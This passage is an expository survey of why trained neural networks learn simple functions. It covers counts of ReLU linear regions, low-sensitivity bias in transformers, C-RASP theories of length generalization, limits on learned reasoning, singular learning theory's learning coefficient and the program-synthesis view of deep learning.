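Deep ReLU networks can have exponentially many flat pieces, but trained networks seem to have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. A neuron adds a bend where its weighted sum crosses zero. If the sum changes at a moderate rate along the line, it crosses zero only a few times.

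Telgarsky's sawtooth gets its many linear pieces from precisely coordinated weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues observed that small enough changes never reduce the number of pieces, which is consistent with this result because the changes may have to be very small.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorize random yes-or-no labels for points in a plane, a task in which extra pieces should help. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces before training, whereas the formula of Montúfar and colleagues shows that this architecture can reach at least 34.7 million. Memorizing more points increased the number of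 pieces, but only to a small multiple of the starting value, and training failed when there were too many points.

The theorem assumes limits on the gradients and biases, and training could break those limits, so the evidence about trained networks comes from experiments, all with small networks. The number of pieces is also a crude measure of what a network has learned, since many different functions can be made from 4,608 pieces.

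Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number of pieces near the training data drops sharply late in training, as the network becomes more robust to small adversarial changes in its input. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) reports similar experiments and offers a partial explanation. Patel and Montúfar measured the average density of folds around the data, after adding a little noise to the biases, and proved an upper bound on it that depends on the ranks of the weight matrices. There is separate evidence that training favours matrices of low rank, which would limit the number of folds.

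### Sensitivity

Another measure of simplicity, suited to functions of bits, is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output, averaged over all inputs. With 101 bits, average sensitivity is 1 for a function that returns the first bit, about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, tested whether transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. They generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and checked the transformers' outputs on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was largest with the fewest examples. This repeated a 2023 result by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

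Hahn and Rofin's explanation starts from the fact that attention averages over tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, each coded as 1 or −1, flipping one token changes the average by only 0.02. The network has to amplify this change for it to reverse the answer. Layer normalization can do so because it divides by the spread of a vector's entries, which can be close to zero. But when the spread is that small, a tiny change to the weights alters it enough to change the answer.

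They turned this into a theorem about how much a small random change to the weights alters the output. For transformers that answer 1 or −1 and are much wider than they are deep, the average squared change on long enough inputs is at least about

average sensitivity / n

where n is the number of input bits. For parity this is 1, as large an error as answering 0 every time. For majority it approaches zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no difficulty. Chiang and Cholak had built a transformer for parity by hand in 2022 and found that training couldn't reach it. Hahn and Rofin's result suggests why: the correct settings are isolated points, and nearby settings give little sign of them.

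In experiments, transformers could still learn parity on short inputs. With 25 bits, the loss in the successful runs dropped suddenly, just as the network became highly sensitive to changes in its weights. Having the transformer write out the parity of the bits read so far removes the difficulty, because each step then depends on only two bits.

The theorem describes the surroundings of a solution, not the path that training takes. It also covers only transformers in which every token can attend to every other, unlike most language models. There is some evidence that the pattern is more general. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity also goes with flatter minima and better robustness when the function isn't a yes-or-no function of bits. (At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely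 raise the loss.)

### Which skills carry over to longer texts

Transformers trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones, but not on every task. For example, they still compute majority correctly on longer inputs but fail on parity. Both tasks are in TC0, so circuit complexity doesn't explain the difference.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains length generalization with a small programming language called C-RASP. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". To compute a majority, it counts the a's and the b's and compares the totals. An extended version can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating patterns of positions. Even this version can't compute parity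 or copy arbitrary strings. It also can't tell whether the last letter other than "e" was a "b", because counts don't record which letter came last.

Their theorem is about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2, and picks one that nearly minimizes a penalty on layers, heads, precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then beyond some n the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one fails on some training input once n is large enough.

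Transformers trained in the ordinary way behaved as predicted. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The tests covered 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize). The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that have a program in the extended version and failed on the four that provably have none.

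### A ceiling on learned reasoning

A transformer with hand-set weights can carry out any computation if it writes out its reasoning. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this ability remains when the transformer has to learn the steps from short examples and apply them to longer problems. They proved that if a C-RASP program can produce every written step, the problem is in TC0. Their idealized learner will therefore keep failing on longer inputs for any problem outside TC0, however long its training examples are.

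This depends on several assumptions:

- The transformer uses the same finite set of tokens for problems of every size.
- It has either no information about positions or a separate learned vector for each position. Kraus and colleagues expect the same result for the rotary encodings in many current models.
- The learner fits every example up to the training length and applies the penalty of Huang and colleagues. No real optimizer works this way.
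- Success means being right at test lengths that may grow arbitrarily fast compared with the training length. The theorem doesn't rule out success at, say, twice the training length.

The ceiling applies to composing permutations of five objects only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

The limit disappears if the set of tokens can grow with the problem. The usual way to simulate a Turing machine is to look up the last symbol written in a tape cell, which C-RASP can't do. Kraus and colleagues instead give each cell its own token and record changes rather than values. If a cell starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell now contains 1. Counting is enough to work this out, so any computation becomes learnable. The record grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

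The format of the steps also matters for problems inside TC0. For parity, a transformer can alternate "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer, and the method needs only counting. Small transformers trained with this format on lengths up to 30 still worked at length 60, whereas those trained with a more obvious format failed.

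Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, applies this limit to language. Evaluating sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that", nested to any depth, is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealized learner can't master this task at every depth. Wei uses this result to explain why transformers score 40.6% on a test of unfamiliar sentence structures, while systems with built-in grammatical knowledge score 70.8%. But the test nests structures at most 12 deep, so a theorem about unlimited depth can't explain the failures there.

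### Counting the parameters that matter

One possible reason training favours simple functions is that they occupy more of the space of weights. The earlier example of the network f(x) = abx, whose two weights carried information only jointly, shows how this can happen.

Suppose the correct output is always zero and the average of x² is 1, so the loss is a²b². This loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross centred on a = b = 0. A loss of a² + b² is zero only at a = b = 0. The next table compares the areas where each loss is below a threshold, with a and b between −1 and 1.

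| Loss below | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

In the square where a and b each range from −1 to 1, the area where a² + b² is below a small threshold ε is πε, and the area where a²b² is below ε is 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε in such a formula, ignoring logarithms. It is 1 for a² + b², as expected for two free parameters, and 1/2 for a²b².

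Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, treats 2λ as the effective number of parameters. This number is 2 for the ordinary loss and 1 for abx, which makes sense because the function depends only on the product ab. Counting the directions in which the loss is curved would wrongly give zero at a = b = 0, because the loss has no curvature there in any direction.

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates those probabilities on the data. After a million examples, most of the probability is on settings whose loss is within roughly a millionth of the minimum. At that tolerance, the cross in the table has about 10,000 times the area of the ordinary minimum, so solutions with a low learning coefficient have a large advantage.

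Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed adapting this theory to trained networks. They replaced the loss with the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original, because two settings of the weights with the same loss may compute different functions and because real networks rarely finish training at an exact minimum. They also measured the learning coefficient at a chosen threshold instead of letting the threshold shrink to zero, so that nearly identical functions count as the same.

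The effective number of parameters can depend on the loss threshold. Suppose the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴. At thresholds well above 0.0001, the w⁴ term dominates and the effective number of parameters is one half. At thresholds well below 0.0001, the 0.01w² term dominates and the number is one. Bushnaq and colleagues left open how to choose the threshold.

Bushnaq and colleagues identified three features of a network that make parameters redundant: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that are active on the same inputs. For example, if two neurons always have the same output on the data, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Such redundancy depends on the data, unlike the symmetries discussed earlier. They proposed a set of coordinates, the interaction basis, that removes the first two kinds of redundancy. They expected a description without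 redundant parameters to be easier to interpret, and reported some evidence that its parts interact less.

### Training as a search for programs

Zach Furman argues for a more ambitious view in the post *Deep learning as program synthesis*, which is that training searches for programs. Furman compares a network to a chip whose generic logic blocks an engineer can configure into different circuits. Every configuration has the same number of bits, but some circuits are much simpler than others because they leave many blocks unused. Similarly, a network's weights determine an "effective program", which computes the function. This program can be much simpler than the number of weights suggests, because some weights can be redundant.

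Furman suggests that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight. As evidence, Furman cites structures that researchers have found inside trained networks, such as a transformer's algorithm for adding numbers on a clock face and image features built from simpler ones.

One objection is that the claim is trivial, since every network is already a program. Furman replies that the claim is about the search that training performs. Fitting a polynomial also produces a program, but only of a kind someone chose beforehand. A network can represent almost any efficient computation, and training still tends to find simple ones. Another objection is that "simple functions" would describe the result just as well as "simple programs". Furman answers that gradient descent depends on how a network implements its function,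 and two networks with the same function can have different gradients. The rescaled exclusive-or network is an example.

Parity is a more serious problem for the comparison with Solomonoff induction. A program for the parity of 30 chosen bits is very short, yet gradient descent doesn't find it. Furman accepts that gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in such cases, and gives pseudorandom functions as another example. A network can have weights that compute these functions, but no training run of practical length could find those weights without breaking the cryptography. So a bias toward short programs doesn't fully describe what training finds, and a bias toward low sensitivity fits the parity case better.

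Furman also concedes that a preference for simple programs helps only if real-world tasks have simple solutions, which would itself need explaining. Furman acknowledges that nobody has precisely defined an effective program, and without a definition it is hard to say what evidence would refute the view.

### What a bound on learned functions must specify

We can limit what a network could represent by describing only its architecture, but to limit what training finds we also have to specify the starting weights, the data and the optimizer, because any of these can change which function training finds.

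Whether gradient descent can learn the parity of all the inputs depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that it learns this parity efficiently when every starting weight has the same size and a random sign. Adding enough random noise to those weights prevents this. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn any parity above a minimum size when trained by gradient descent with perturbations. The two theorems are compatible only because they assume different training conditions.

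The labels used in training also matter. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of pictures of sloping lines, and the task was to compute the parity of the slopes. With many pictures, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress. The network learned much faster when it was also trained on the slope of each line, although it could represent the same functions in both cases.

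Even with an idealized learner in place of the optimizer, guaranteeing success at every length requires knowing how long the training examples have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the C-RASP program to be learned, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Such a program can require, for example, that the number of z's in a text equal the number of x's times the number of y's, so it can encode any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers. If a sufficient length were computable, running the program on every text up to that length would show whether the equations have a solution. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

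If the transformer's precision is fixed, we can calculate a sufficient length for the training examples. This length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and Yang and colleagues proved that some programs need examples that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that transformers often generalize rather quickly in experiments. Huang and colleagues' transformers mastered 13 languages from training examples of no more than 50 symbols.
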